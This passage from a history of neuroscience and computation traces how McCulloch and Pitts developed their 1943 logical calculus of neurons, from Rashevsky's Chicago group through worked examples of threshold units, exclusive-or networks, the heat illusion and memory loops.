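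The obvious remedy is to treat A's successive impulses as separate events at separate times. McCulloch recalled that he did not yet have the notion of delay, although according to Piccinini he was already adding time subscripts to his symbols. Subscripts distinguish the impulses, but each impulse in A still depends on the one a full circuit earlier, which depends on the one before that, and so on without limit.

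### Mapping the cortex at Yale

During the Depression McCulloch took a job at Rockland State Hospital, where he spent more than a year of evenings helping the psychiatrist Eilhard von Domarus put his thesis on the philosophical foundations of psychiatry into English. The thesis was for Filmer Northrop, a Yale philosopher who held that a science matures when it moves from collecting facts to deducing them from a formal theory.

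In 1934 McCulloch moved to Yale to work with the Dutch physiologist Joannes Dusser de Barenne, who studied the cerebral cortex with strychnine, a poison that excites nerve cells. In his early experiments on cats, Dusser de Barenne had exposed the cortex under anaesthetic and dabbed a few square millimetres of it with a 1 per cent solution, dyed blue so that he could see the treated patch. After the cat woke, he watched for signs such as oversensitive skin.

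At Yale, Dusser de Barenne and McCulloch combined strychnine with electrical recording. Large, rapid waves, which they called strychnine spikes, appeared at the treated patch and in certain other areas. Sometimes strychnine on area A produced spikes in area B, but strychnine on B produced none in A. In 1939 they argued that nerve cells in A must send fibres that end in B, so the method could trace pathways as well as mark out areas. They published more than 20 papers together before Dusser de Barenne died in 1940.

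McCulloch later wrote that the Yale work had proved to him that brains compute thoughts as machines calculate numbers. The maps from that work fall far short of proving this, because they showed which areas of cortex could excite which others, but not how any single cell combined its inputs. Jerome Lettvin, who met McCulloch as a medical student and became a lifelong friend, still considered the maps reliable decades later, although finer anatomical methods had replaced the technique by the time he wrote *Warren and Walter*.

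McCulloch kept up his logic at Yale. He heard the logician Frederic Fitch lecture on the theory of deduction in *Principia Mathematica*, and urged Fitch to work on the logic of nerve networks. He also talked with Joseph Woodger, who wanted to express biology in axioms. In a 1943 letter that Piccinini quotes, McCulloch wrote that he owed much of his persistence to these two men. Until then he had used the notation of *Principia* only to keep track of activity in networks.

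### Rashevsky's mathematical biophysics

A group at the University of Chicago was already publishing mathematical theories of nerve networks, but these theories did not use logic. The group's founder, Nicolas Rashevsky, had trained as a theoretical physicist in Kiev and emigrated to the United States in 1924. Abraham (2004), in *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics*, describes Rashevsky's work at Westinghouse on droplets that split when they grow to a certain size. Rashevsky asked a biologist whether living cells divided in the same way, and the biologist replied that nobody knew or could know, because this was biology. Rashevsky took up the problem, and by the early 1930s he had moved on to nerves.

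Rashevsky began with systems far simpler than real ones, as physicists do when they treat gas molecules as billiard balls, and meant to add detail later. Many physiologists were unconvinced. They wanted predictions they could test, whereas he valued his theories for simplifying complex processes. He also did hardly any laboratory work. The theoretical neuroscientist Jack Cowan told a story in which the head of physiology at Chicago asked Rashevsky where his apparatus was, and he replied that he was a mathematical biologist.

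Rashevsky's theory of the single nerve fibre has two factors, one excitatory and one inhibitory. A stimulus increases both, and each drifts back towards its resting level. Householder, in *Studies in the Mathematical Theory of Excitation*, set out the general equations. With *e* for the excitatory factor, *i* for the inhibitory one and *S* for the strength of the stimulus, Rashevsky's version can be written as

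de/dt = aS − k(e − e₀)

di/dt = bS − m(i − i₀)

Here e₀ and i₀ are the resting levels, and a, b, k and m are constants of the fibre. The fibre is excited whenever *e* is greater than *i*. At rest *i* is greater, so nothing happens. Suppose that e₀ = 0, i₀ = 1, k = 2 and m = 0.5, and that a steady stimulus makes aS = 6 and bS = 1.5:

| Time since the stimulus began | e | i | Excited? |
|---|---|---|---|
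| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | no |
| 0.25 | 1.18 | 1.35 | no |
| 1 | 2.59 | 2.18 | yes |
| 2 | 2.95 | 2.90 | yes |
| 3 | 2.99 | 3.33 | no |

The excitatory factor rises quickly and levels off at 3. The inhibitory factor rises more slowly but goes on towards 4, so the excitation ends although the stimulus continues.

Real fibres often fire repeatedly under a steady stimulus, but these equations allow only one period of excitation. Householder, a member of Rashevsky's group, therefore let the two factors affect each other, so that they could oscillate and the fibre could discharge several times. A stronger stimulus gave more discharges, but always at the same frequency. This did not match Adrian's recordings from stretched muscle, in which the frequency rose with the stimulus.

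In its network models, the group mainly used the frequency of impulses in each fibre and ignored individual impulses. Incoming fibres contributed to *e* or *i* at the next fibre, and these two quantities determined how strongly that fibre responded. Rashevsky proposed such networks for conditioned reflexes, for judging which of two things is larger, and even for rational thinking.

Some of the networks had loops. In *Conditioning Circuits* (1938), Householder analysed Rashevsky's suggestion that neurons exciting one another in a circuit could stay permanently active and so produce a conditioned reflex. He estimated how long such a circuit would take to reach its steady state. The Chicago group was using loops to explain normal learning three years before McCulloch arrived in the city, though Piccinini found no evidence that McCulloch studied Householder's work.

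Householder's *A theory of steady-state activity in nerve-fiber networks* (1941) began a series of four papers on the levels at which activity settles under constant stimulation. He assumed that each fibre's steady activity was a linear function of its stimulus, and worked through particular arrangements, such as a single loop and several loops sharing one synapse. Pitts then worked on the same problem for networks of any shape.

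### Pitts's networks

Pitts attended the university as a teenager without enrolling. His first paper, *Some observations on the simple neuron circuit*, appeared in September 1942 in the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, which Rashevsky had founded in 1939. In *The Linear Theory of Neuron Networks* (1942), Pitts made Householder's assumption slightly more realistic by treating a fibre as silent below its threshold. Above the threshold, the fibre's activity rises linearly until it reaches an upper limit.

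A single fibre that feeds back on itself is enough to show how the theory works. Let its threshold be 1. Above that its output is twice the excess, up to a limit of 6, and there is no outside stimulus. In a steady state the output *y* must reproduce itself, which can happen in three ways:

- If the fibre is silent, y = 0.
- If it is in its linear range, y = 2(y − 1), so y = 2.
- If it is at its limit, y = 6.

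All three are consistent with the assumptions. Pitts's general method was the same. He assumed one of the three conditions for each chain of fibres between junctions, solved the resulting linear equations, and kept the solution if it agreed with the conditions he had assumed. With *Q* chains there are 3^Q cases, so ten chains give 59,049. Pitts admitted that the procedure was laborious, but he expected inspection to settle most cases.

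This method finds the steady states without showing which of them a network will reach. In a second part of *The Linear Theory of Neuron Networks*, Pitts (1943) dealt with activity that changes over time. He first divided time into equal steps. If one fibre takes 2 milliseconds to pass on its activity and another takes 3, a chain of two imaginary 1-millisecond fibres can replace the first, and a chain of three can replace the second. This replacement works whenever the ratios between the times are fractions of whole numbers, and no measurement could show that they are not. Activity at each step then depends only on activity at earlier steps, and difference equations replace differential ones.

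In the example, each new output is twice the excess of the last output over 1. If the fibre's output starts at 2.1, just above the middle steady state, it rises through 2.2, 2.4, 2.8, 3.6 and 5.2 and then stays at 6. If it starts at 1.9, it falls through 1.8, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.4 to 0. The steady state at 2 is unstable because any deviation from it doubles at every step. In a larger network, the deviation is usually a sum of several parts, each multiplied by its own constant at every step. If all the constants are smaller than 1 in size, the network settles. If one is larger, the activity normally moves further and further from the steady state, and a constant of −1 produces a steady oscillation.

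Pitts then took up what he called the inverse network problem, which was to find a network that produces a given pattern of activity over time. He solved part of it with "rosettes", groups of loops of different lengths that share one synapse. For example, if one loop returns the activity at the shared synapse at full strength after one step and another does so after two, and a constant stimulus makes up for the thresholds, each value is the sum of the previous two. The activity then runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on until a fibre reaches its limit. By choosing the lengths and strengths of the loops, Pitts could produce a large class of patterns. He also showed that a set of separate rosettes could reproduce the activity of any finite network. He expected the inverse problem to give the most fruitful and practically useful results, and he and McCulloch took up the same problem for logical expressions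 later that year.

Pitts had made time discrete, but activity could still take any value between zero and the limit. His "Boole's operator" replaces a function's value at one step with its value at the next and, despite its name, has no connection with Boole's logic.

Pitts also worked on a mathematical theory of learning from repeated trials that did not involve neurons. As a prank, he and Lettvin published a theory of mental illness in Rashevsky's style, with two differential equations for the intensity of a patient's emotion and activity. According to Lettvin, nobody noticed that it was a prank.

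### Pitts before 1942

Easterling (2001), in *Walter Pitts*, calls the details of Pitts's life sketchy, and Kay writes that he left no paper trail and destroyed much of his work in the late 1950s. Pitts was born in 1923 and never earned a degree. The main witness for his youth is Lettvin, who met him in 1938 or 1939, when Pitts was 15 and Lettvin 18. Pitts had left his family and never spoke to them again. He had no high school diploma, lived on odd jobs at the university, and was studying logic with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The 1943 paper adapts Carnap's notation, which supports the connection between them.

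The stories about Pitts's childhood are less reliable. Lettvin said Pitts told him that bullies chased Pitts into a public library when he was 12, and that he found *Principia Mathematica* there. In *Warren and Walter*, Pitts comes back every day for a week, from opening to closing time, and reads all three volumes. In an interview that Abraham quotes, Lettvin said Pitts stayed after the library closed and read for three days. Pitts then wrote to Bertrand Russell about problems in the first volume, and Russell invited him to study in England. The Engines of Our Ingenuity dates the letter to 1935 and treats it as fact. Piccinini reports only that Pitts told friends he had read the whole work at about 12.

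Accounts also differ on how Pitts met Russell and Carnap. In Piccinini's, Pitts attended a lecture by Russell in Chicago around 1938 and met Lettvin in the audience. In one that Abraham takes from the writer Pamela McCorduck, Pitts ran away because his father wanted him to leave school and earn money. In a park he met an older man called Bert, who recommended Carnap's new book and turned out to be Russell. In Information Philosopher's *Walter Pitts*, Russell sent him to Carnap after a lecture. Pitts walked into Carnap's office with a marked-up copy of the book and left without giving an address, and Carnap took months to find him. In both McCorduck's and Information Philosopher's versions, Russell directed Pitts to Carnap and Pitts found fault with Carnap's book. The meeting in the park has the least support.

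### The collaboration

McCulloch moved to the University of Illinois's medical school in Chicago in September 1941. He remembered presenting his ideas to Rashevsky's seminar that year and meeting Pitts there. Lettvin remembered introducing them at one of the seminars, which McCulloch began attending that winter. Piccinini dates the meeting to around the end of 1941, and Abraham dates it to early 1942.

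Both men were interested in loops. McCulloch no longer thought of them only as a fault, and now wanted them to account for the early stages of memory and for conditioning, as well as for anxiety, compulsive behaviour and pain that persists after a limb is amputated. Pitts and Lettvin moved in with McCulloch's family for about a year. According to Abraham, the paper was finished by the end of 1942, but in May 1943 McCulloch was still telling a meeting of psychiatrists that the work should come to fruition in the next year or two. The paper was published that December.

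McCulloch credited Pitts with the mathematics, writing that the treatment of loops depended on "modular mathematics of which I knew nothing". In modular arithmetic, numbers start again after reaching a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so it suits an impulse that returns to the same neuron every few steps. Pitts also supplied the rigorous terminology, which he drew from Carnap. Aizawa (2012), in *Warren McCulloch's Turn to Cybernetics*, concludes that Pitts brought clarity and rigour to views McCulloch already held.

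Lettvin said in one account that Pitts had come to see the brain as a logical machine on his own, before he met McCulloch. Piccinini found no other evidence for this. Pitts's own papers contain no such idea, and nobody in Rashevsky's group had described networks of neurons in terms of logic or computation. Piccinini therefore thinks the idea probably came from McCulloch.

Pitts's papers do not mention logic, but this is weaker evidence about the origin of the logical theory than it looks. They came out between September 1942 and 1943, when he was already working on the theory with McCulloch, so he may simply have kept the two projects apart. Lettvin's testimony is also inconsistent. In *Warren and Walter* he wrote that he did not know who had contributed what. He also wrote that neither man connected the work with Leibniz until the 1950s, but in the interview he said Pitts was reading Leibniz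 on logical machines at the time of the collaboration. He was sure that neither of them knew Turing's paper, although they compared their networks with Turing machines in the 1943 paper, and McCulloch said in 1948 that reading Turing had led him in the right direction. On balance, McCulloch is the more likely source of the logical theory.

Pitts nevertheless did more than tidy up McCulloch's ideas. The two men built their theory on equal time steps like those in Pitts's work on networks. An impulse could then depend only on what had happened one step before, so no event in a loop had to be among its own causes.

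## The 1943 paper: building logical functions from neurons

McCulloch and Pitts wanted to calculate the behaviour of any given network, and to find a network that behaves in a specified way, when one exists. For relay circuits, Shannon had called the corresponding tasks analysis and synthesis. Pitts had already worked on both problems for networks whose activity could take any value up to a limit, and Piccinini treats the 1943 problems as their logical counterparts. Because the new neurons could only fire or stay silent, McCulloch and Pitts could use a logical formula to specify exactly when each one fired.

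The paper is hard to read, partly because of the notation it takes from Carnap and *Principia Mathematica*. Lettvin helped draw the figures but did not understand the work at the time. The computer scientist Manuel Blum conceded in 1977, in *Notes on McCulloch-Pitts A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous*, that the notation was "perhaps, not the best", although he reported that the journal's referee had found no wasted words.

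In simpler notation, N₁(t) means that neuron 1 fires at time t, where t counts synaptic delays from some starting moment. The formula N₂(t) = N₁(t−1) means that neuron 2 fires whenever neuron 1 fired one step earlier, and at no other time.

### The five assumptions

McCulloch and Pitts made five assumptions about neurons and networks:

1. A neuron either fires or does not.
2. To fire, a neuron needs a fixed number of active excitatory synapses within the period of latent addition. This number does not depend on the neuron's earlier activity or on where the synapses lie.
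3. The only delay that matters is the synaptic delay.
4. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing at that moment.
5. The structure of the network does not change.

McCulloch and Pitts believed that real nervous systems break two of these rules, because the number of synapses needed to excite a cell can change, and so can the structure of the network. Earlier activity can make a cell temporarily easier to excite, which they called facilitation, or harder to excite, which they called extinction. Learning can alter a network permanently, so that a stimulus that used to have no effect now has one. They argued that a fictitious network of unchanging neurons could produce the same results as a network that changes in these ways. But, they wrote, "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They attributed facilitation and extinction to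 continuous changes in threshold, which had electrical and chemical causes, and thought learning was a lasting change that could survive sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma.

McCulloch and Pitts assumed that inhibition was absolute and promised to show that the choice made no difference. They left open whether the assumption was true, although Piccinini writes that they admitted it was false.

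McCulloch and Pitts were more definite that inhibition acts directly on the cell. Physiologists had been able to explain inhibition without any special synapses. In that explanation, some fibres can excite a cell only with the help of intermediate neurons. If other fibres have just used those neurons and left them hard to excite, the first fibres will fail, and the cell will appear inhibited. But some inhibition takes less than a millisecond, and a route through an intermediate neuron takes longer because it involves two synaptic delays. McCulloch and Pitts therefore concluded that some synapses must inhibit directly.

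Lettvin later wrote that McCulloch and Pitts came to think of single neurons as performing logical operations mainly because of David Lloyd's experiments of 1939–1941, which demonstrated direct excitation and inhibition between nerve cells. Piccinini doubts this. McCulloch had held the logical view for years, the paper does not cite Lloyd, and Lettvin himself once said in conversation that Lloyd's work had nothing to do with it. The paper cites only three works, all on logic and none by Shannon.

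McCulloch and Pitts's equations work only if all synaptic delays are equally long and all the neurons are synchronized. Piccinini calls this assumption crucial because it allowed them to replace the differential equations of Rashevsky's group with a logic of separate time steps.

### The firing rule

Suppose that a neuron has *p* excitatory inputs. Let x₁ be 1 if the first of them fired at time t−1 and 0 if it did not, and so on up to xₚ. Let n₁, …, nₚ be the number of synapses that each input has on the neuron, and let T be its threshold. The neuron fires at time t if

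n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ + … + nₚxₚ ≥ T

and no inhibitory input fired at time t−1. Otherwise it stays silent. A unit that follows this rule is now known as a McCulloch–Pitts neuron.

McCulloch and Pitts wrote the rule in logic as their equation (1). They considered every group of excitatory inputs that together have enough synapses to make the neuron fire. The neuron fires if, one step earlier, every member of at least one such group fired and no inhibitory input did. Their threshold is one less than T, because the number of active synapses has to exceed it. It is also greater than 0, so if thresholds are whole numbers, a neuron needs at least two active synapses. This agrees with their statement that nobody had seen a single synapse set off an impulse.

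For example, let inputs X, Y and Z have one synapse each on a neuron with T = 2. The groups with enough synapses are XY, XZ, YZ and XYZ, so the neuron fires if

(X AND Y) OR (X AND Z) OR (Y AND Z) OR (X AND Y AND Z)

was true one step earlier. The last term adds nothing, and the rest is the rule for the three-person vote. A single neuron can therefore do the work of Shannon's five contacts. If the neuron also has an inhibitory input W, the whole expression gains "AND NOT W", so W can veto even a unanimous vote. If X has two synapses instead of one, X alone is enough, and without W the rule becomes X OR (Y AND Z).

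The number of synapses thus works like a weight, since an input with two synapses counts twice as much as an input with one. But these weights are positive whole numbers and never change. Piccinini quotes Christof Koch and Idan Segev, who in 2000 described McCulloch and Pitts's units as having "appropriate synaptic weights". This description fits later linear threshold units, whose weights can be any real numbers, better than the neurons of 1943. Inhibition in a linear threshold unit is a negative weight, which enough excitation can usually outweigh, but no amount of excitation can overcome an inhibitory synapse in the 1943 model.

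### Four basic networks

McCulloch and Pitts drew four small networks, from which they could build all the others that have no loops. The output neuron in each needs two active excitatory synapses to fire:

| Network | Synapses on the output neuron | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | two from neuron 1 | N₂(t) = N₁(t−1) |
| OR | two from neuron 1 and two from neuron 2 | N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) OR N₂(t−1) |
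| AND | one from neuron 1 and one from neuron 2 | N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) AND N₂(t−1) |
| AND-NOT | two excitatory from neuron 1 and one inhibitory from neuron 2 | N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) AND NOT N₂(t−1) |

The OR and AND networks differ only in how many synapses each input has on the output neuron, which needs two active synapses to fire. Each input has two in the OR network, so either can fire the output neuron alone, but only one in the AND network, so both must fire.

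The delay network passes on an impulse one time step later. It computes nothing by itself, but it lets a network compare events that happened at different times. McCulloch and Pitts wrote the time of each event into the formula, while Shannon's algebra had no symbol for such a delay.

### From a network to a formula

McCulloch and Pitts defined the formulas they allowed, which they called temporal propositional expressions, step by step. The simplest mean only that a certain input neuron fires at time t. If A and B are allowed, then so are "A was true one step earlier", "A OR B", "A AND B" and "A AND NOT B". Nothing else is allowed. NOT appears only after AND, so "NOT A" is not allowed by itself.

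Theorem I states that for every neuron in a network without loops, such a formula describes, in terms of the network's inputs, exactly when the neuron fires. The inputs are the neurons that receive no synapses from other neurons.

The proof works backwards from the neuron in question. Equation (1) gives its firing in terms of the neurons that connect directly to it. The proof then substitutes the equation for each of these neurons that is not an input, and repeats this until only input neurons remain in the formula. The process must end because each substitution moves one step back along the connections, and no chain of connections returns to its starting point.

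The result is an allowed formula because equation (1) is itself an allowed formula. A neuron fires only if some group of its excitatory inputs has fired, and the equation expresses this condition using only AND and OR. It adds the inhibitory inputs with AND NOT. For example, a neuron with excitatory part E and inhibitory inputs I and J fires exactly when E AND NOT (I OR J) was true one time step earlier.

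### From a formula to a network

Theorem II is the converse. For every allowed formula, some network without loops contains a neuron that fires when the formula is true, possibly a fixed number of steps late. McCulloch and Pitts called a formula realisable in the narrow sense if a neuron could match it without delay, and realisable in the extended sense if a fixed delay was necessary.

McCulloch and Pitts proved the theorem by building the network from the innermost part of the formula outwards, using one of the four basic networks for each operation. The inputs to each operation must arrive at the same time. If the network for A takes *m* steps and the network for B takes *n*, adding *n* delay neurons after A and *m* after B makes both results arrive after *m* + *n* steps. The network that combines them takes one more step. Delaying "A AND B" gives the same result as delaying A and B separately,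 and the same is true of OR and AND NOT, so the extra delays postpone the answer without changing it.

Different networks can compute the formula X OR (Y AND Z). In one, a neuron computes Y AND Z in a single step while a delay neuron holds back X. An OR neuron then combines the two, so the answer comes after two steps. The single neuron described earlier, with two synapses from X and one each from Y and Z, gives the same answer after one step. McCulloch and Pitts noted that any allowed formula has indefinitely many different networks.

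Piccinini points out that the proof is not quite a complete mathematical induction, because it does not show how to combine networks of arbitrary size, but he regards this as an unimportant technicality. The construction is clear enough, since the output neurons of the smaller networks become the inputs of the network that combines them.

### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true, shows how the method works, although McCulloch and Pitts did not use it as an example. It is the rule for the sum digit in the rightmost column of Shannon's adder. In the allowed notation it is

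(X AND NOT Y) OR (Y AND NOT X)

The formula requires two AND-NOT networks and one OR network. Neuron A has two excitatory synapses from X and an inhibitory one from Y. Neuron B has two excitatory synapses from Y and an inhibitory one from X. Neuron C has two excitatory synapses from each of A and B. Every neuron has T = 2.

| X at t−2 | Y at t−2 | A at t−1 | B at t−1 | C at t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
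| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When X and Y fire together, each vetoes the neuron that the other excites, and C stays silent.

A single McCulloch–Pitts neuron cannot compute exclusive or, which requires it to fire when either X or Y fires alone but not when both fire. An inhibitory synapse from either input would prevent the neuron from firing when that input fired alone. Without inhibition, a neuron that fires for X alone also fires when X and Y fire together, because Y can only add excitation.

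Adding two binary digits also requires a carry, which is X AND Y. One AND neuron computes the carry in a single step, so a delay neuron must hold it for another step for it to arrive with the sum digit. Five neurons are therefore enough to add two digits.

### Why no neuron can compute NOT alone

Theorem III describes the allowed formulas in terms of truth tables. A formula may use any of the usual logical operations to combine statements that certain inputs fired at particular earlier times. It is equivalent to an allowed formula if and only if it is false when all these statements are false. In other words, the neuron must not fire if none of its inputs fired at the relevant times. The original printing has "and only if" where it should have "if and only if".

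One half of the proof follows from the definition of an allowed formula. If A and B are both false, then "A OR B", "A AND B" and "A AND NOT B" are all false, and moving a false statement to an earlier time does not make it true. So a formula built from any number of these operations is false when every input is silent.

The other half uses the disjunctive normal form, an OR of ANDs. If the result in the all-silent row is 0, every term contains at least one input without a NOT. A term such as X AND NOT Y AND NOT Z can then be rewritten as X AND NOT (Y OR Z), which uses only allowed operations, and OR joins the terms together. A term such as NOT X AND NOT Y can't be rewritten this way because it has no input without a NOT to put before the AND NOT.

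The theorem excludes half of all Boolean functions, because the truth-table row where all inputs are silent must contain a 0, while the other rows may contain anything. Of the 16 functions of two inputs, eight are possible. The impossible ones include NOT X, "if X then Y" and "X and Y agree". The last describes Shannon's staircase lamp, which was lit when both switches were at 0. Its opposite, exclusive-or, takes only three neurons.

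A network can compute the missing functions if one input fires at every step. If C is such an input, C AND NOT X equals NOT X, so the AND-NOT network computes NOT X. Shannon did not have this difficulty because a relay's break contact conducts while the relay is at rest, and a battery supplies the current. The constantly active input plays the same role as the battery. Without such an input, Theorem III amounts to the condition McCulloch had placed on his psychons, that none could occur unless something had caused it.

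Theorem II also allowed McCulloch and Pitts to build a single-neuron detector for any pattern of firing and silence except complete silence. To detect X and Z firing while Y is silent, the neuron needs one synapse from each of X and Z, an inhibitory synapse from Y, and T = 2. A network can therefore compute, in two steps, any truth table that gives 0 when all inputs are silent. It uses one detector for each row whose result is 1 and an OR neuron to combine them. This is fast, but *n* inputs may require up to 2ⁿ − 1 detectors.

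Blum also emphasised that networks need inhibition to be powerful. With only the delay, OR and AND networks, extra input activity could never silence a neuron that would otherwise have fired, so even exclusive-or would be impossible. According to Blum, neurophysiologists objected that there was no evidence for inhibition in the cortex, McCulloch and Pitts introduced it because it was mathematically necessary, and experiments later found it. The mathematical point is correct, but this account makes the assumption sound more speculative than it was. Sherrington had measured inhibition in the spinal cord, and McCulloch and Pitts gave physiological reasons for placing it at the synapse. A theorem about idealised neurons also could not show that the cortex contains inhibition.

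### Fitch's objection

Frederic Fitch, the Yale logician whose lectures McCulloch had attended, reviewed the paper for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1944. According to Piccinini, Fitch pointed out that the "logical calculus" of the title was not quite a calculus as logicians use the word.

As Piccinini explains, a calculus in this sense has a grammar, which determines which strings of symbols count as formulas, and a deductive system, which determines which formulas can be axioms and which follow from others. There must also be a mechanical way to check whether a chain of formulas obeys the deductive system's rules. McCulloch and Pitts provided a grammar when they defined a temporal propositional expression, but they provided no deductive system. They assigned formulas to neurons and gave methods for moving from a network to a formula and back.

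The objection is correct, but it affects the title more than the results. Theorems I to III require no new rules of inference, because ordinary propositional logic already determines which formulas are equivalent. The paper introduced the translation between formulas and networks.

### The heat illusion

McCulloch and Pitts applied their method to an illusion of temperature. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat. If it stays longer, the person feels only cold, with no warmth beforehand. They let neurons 1 and 2 be the receptors for heat and cold, and neurons 3 and 4 the neurons whose firing means that the person feels heat or cold. For simplicity, they supposed that a cooling had to last two steps to produce a feeling of cold. Their formulas were

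N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) OR [N₂(t−3) AND NOT N₂(t−2)]

N₄(t) = N₂(t−2) AND N₂(t−1)

The person feels heat if the heat receptor has just fired, or if the cold receptor fired and then stopped. The person feels cold if the cold receptor fired twice in a row.

Both formulas are false when all the receptors are silent, so Theorem III allows them. The network needs two more neurons, *a* and *b*. Neuron *a* repeats the cold receptor's signal one step later. An AND network connects *a* and the cold receptor to neuron 4, which therefore fires after two successive cold signals. An AND-NOT network connects the same two neurons to *b*, which fires when a cold signal has come and then stopped. An OR network connects the heat receptor and *b* to neuron 3.

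In the following table the short cooling lasts one step and the long cooling three. The heat receptor stays silent throughout.

| Time step | Short: cold receptor | Short: feels cold | Short: feels heat | Long: cold receptor | Long: feels cold | Long: feels heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
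| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The short cooling produces heat and no cold, as it should. The long cooling produces cold with no warmth beforehand, but at step 6 it also produces heat. McCulloch and Pitts had specified that a long cooling should produce only cold. Their formula fails because it depends on whether the cold signal has stopped, but not on how long it lasted.

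It is easy to correct the formula by adding the condition that the cold receptor was silent one step before the signal:

N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) OR [N₂(t−3) AND NOT N₂(t−2) AND NOT N₂(t−4)]

Now only cooling that lasts a single step produces the sensation of heat. The network needs one more neuron, which repeats *a*'s signal one step later and inhibits *b*. The mistake is therefore in McCulloch and Pitts's description of the illusion, not in their method for turning a description into a network.

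The times are not realistic either. Two synaptic delays take only slightly more than a millisecond, far less time than anyone would hold a cold object to the skin. A realistic network would need much longer chains of delay neurons or some other way of measuring time. McCulloch and Pitts did not claim to have found the actual mechanism, and they remarked that other assumptions about the receptors would lead to different networks with the same illusion. For them, the example showed that the match between perception and the outside world depends on the structure of the network connecting them.

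### When physiological details make no difference

McCulloch and Pitts then returned to the assumptions that were doubtful or false. In three theorems they argued that other assumptions about how a neuron responds would lead to the same results, although perhaps at different times.

Theorem IV deals with inhibition. Under relative inhibition, an active inhibitory synapse raises the neuron's threshold by one instead of blocking it. In one of McCulloch and Pitts's examples, either of two excitatory inputs can fire a neuron when an inhibitory input is silent, but both are needed when it is active. A neuron with a threshold of 2, two synapses from each excitatory input and one inhibitory synapse behaves this way. When the inhibitory input is active, the threshold rises to 3, so the two synapses from one excitatory input are too few, but the four from both are enough.

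Three neurons with absolute inhibition can do the same in two steps. The first fires if either excitatory input is active and the inhibitory input is not. The second fires if both excitatory inputs are active, whatever the inhibitory input does. The third, an OR neuron, fires if either of the first two does. More generally, the rule for relative inhibition is also an allowed formula, so by Theorem II a network with absolute inhibition can realise it.

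The opposite replacement is even simpler. It gives the inhibitory input enough synapses to raise the threshold above what the excitatory inputs can reach. The neuron in the example has four excitatory synapses, so three inhibitory synapses act as a veto by raising the threshold to 5.

Theorem V deals with extinction, the temporary rise in threshold after a neuron has fired. If the threshold is two units higher after one step, one unit higher after two, and normal after that, a neuron with a fixed threshold can imitate this using two chains of neurons that run from it back to itself. The chain of one neuron ends in two inhibitory synapses, and the chain of two neurons ends in one. Whenever the neuron fires, it then inhibits itself by the right amount at the right times. This construction uses relative inhibition, which McCulloch and Pitts can replace with absolute inhibition using Theorem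 IV. The chains form loops, even though the theorem belongs to the part of the paper on networks without loops.

In Theorem VI, McCulloch and Pitts showed that spatial summation, in which several synapses are active at once, can replace facilitation and temporal summation, in which impulses that arrive at different times add together. Delay neurons hold back the earlier impulses until the later ones arrive. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 2 should fire only if its input has fired twice in a row. The input needs one direct synapse on the neuron and one route through a delay neuron, so that the first impulse arrives through the delay as the second arrives directly, and together they reach the threshold. So when physiologists see impulses at long intervals add up in a large network, they cannot infer that single cells add them up.

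These theorems allowed McCulloch and Pitts to use the simplest neuron without claiming that it was accurate. Blum reports that McCulloch drew the wider lesson that the intelligence of a nervous system lies in the complexity of its circuits and not in the neuron.

The theorems also make the theory harder to test. If different kinds of neuron can produce the same responses, researchers cannot tell from the responses alone which kind a nervous system contains. McCulloch and Pitts accepted this, writing that the physiology of the day determined the law of excitation only up to such equivalence. They pointed to studies of timing as the way to distinguish equivalent networks. A replacement network may also need many more neurons than the original, and the theorems set no limit on the number.

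The equivalence does not extend to every physiological detail. All three theorems assume all-or-none impulses and equal time steps, and in Theorem V changes in threshold matter only to the nearest whole number. The theorems therefore cannot show that nothing is lost by ignoring gradual electrical changes within a cell or the fact that real cells are not synchronized. A separate theorem, the seventh, addresses the assumption that a network's structure never changes. In it, McCulloch and Pitts replaced changeable synapses with loops.

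## Loops, memory and the limits of what a network can compute, 1943–1956

The method in Theorem I works backwards from a neuron to the inputs, and it fails when a chain of connections leads back to a neuron it has already passed. McCulloch and Pitts covered networks with loops in a separate part of the 1943 paper, and warned that these networks were "very much more difficult". An impulse can go round a loop indefinitely, so whether a neuron fires now may depend on an event at any time in the past.

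### How a loop stores a fact

The smallest loop is a single neuron with synapses on itself. Suppose that neuron 3 needs two active synapses to fire, and that it has two from neuron 1 and two from its own axon. Its formula is

N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) OR N₃(t−1)

One impulse from neuron 1 makes neuron 3 fire at every later step:

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
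| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Substituting the formula into itself again and again gives

N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) OR N₁(t−2) OR … OR N₁(0) OR N₃(0)

If neuron 3 is silent at the start, it fires exactly when neuron 1 has fired at least once before. A network without loops cannot do this, because its formula covers only a fixed number of past steps. The expansion also resolves McCulloch's old worry that an impulse in a loop would be its own ancestor, because the chain of causes stops at time 0.

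Shannon's self-holding relay works in much the same way, and another contact could switch it off again. An inhibitory synapse from neuron 2 does this for the neuron:

N₃(t) = [N₁(t−1) OR N₃(t−1)] AND NOT N₂(t−1)

McCulloch and Pitts wrote that a loop started by one input and stopped by another could replace a neuron that becomes active by itself and later falls silent.

Other loops record other facts. If neuron 3 has only one synapse from neuron 1 and one from itself, it keeps firing only while neuron 1 fires at every step. If a single impulse travels round a ring of five neurons, each neuron fires every fifth step, so the ring counts in fives.

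A loop records that something happened but not when. An OR neuron fires without showing which of its inputs was active. McCulloch and Pitts concluded from these two facts that our knowledge of the world is "incomplete as to space and indefinite as to time".

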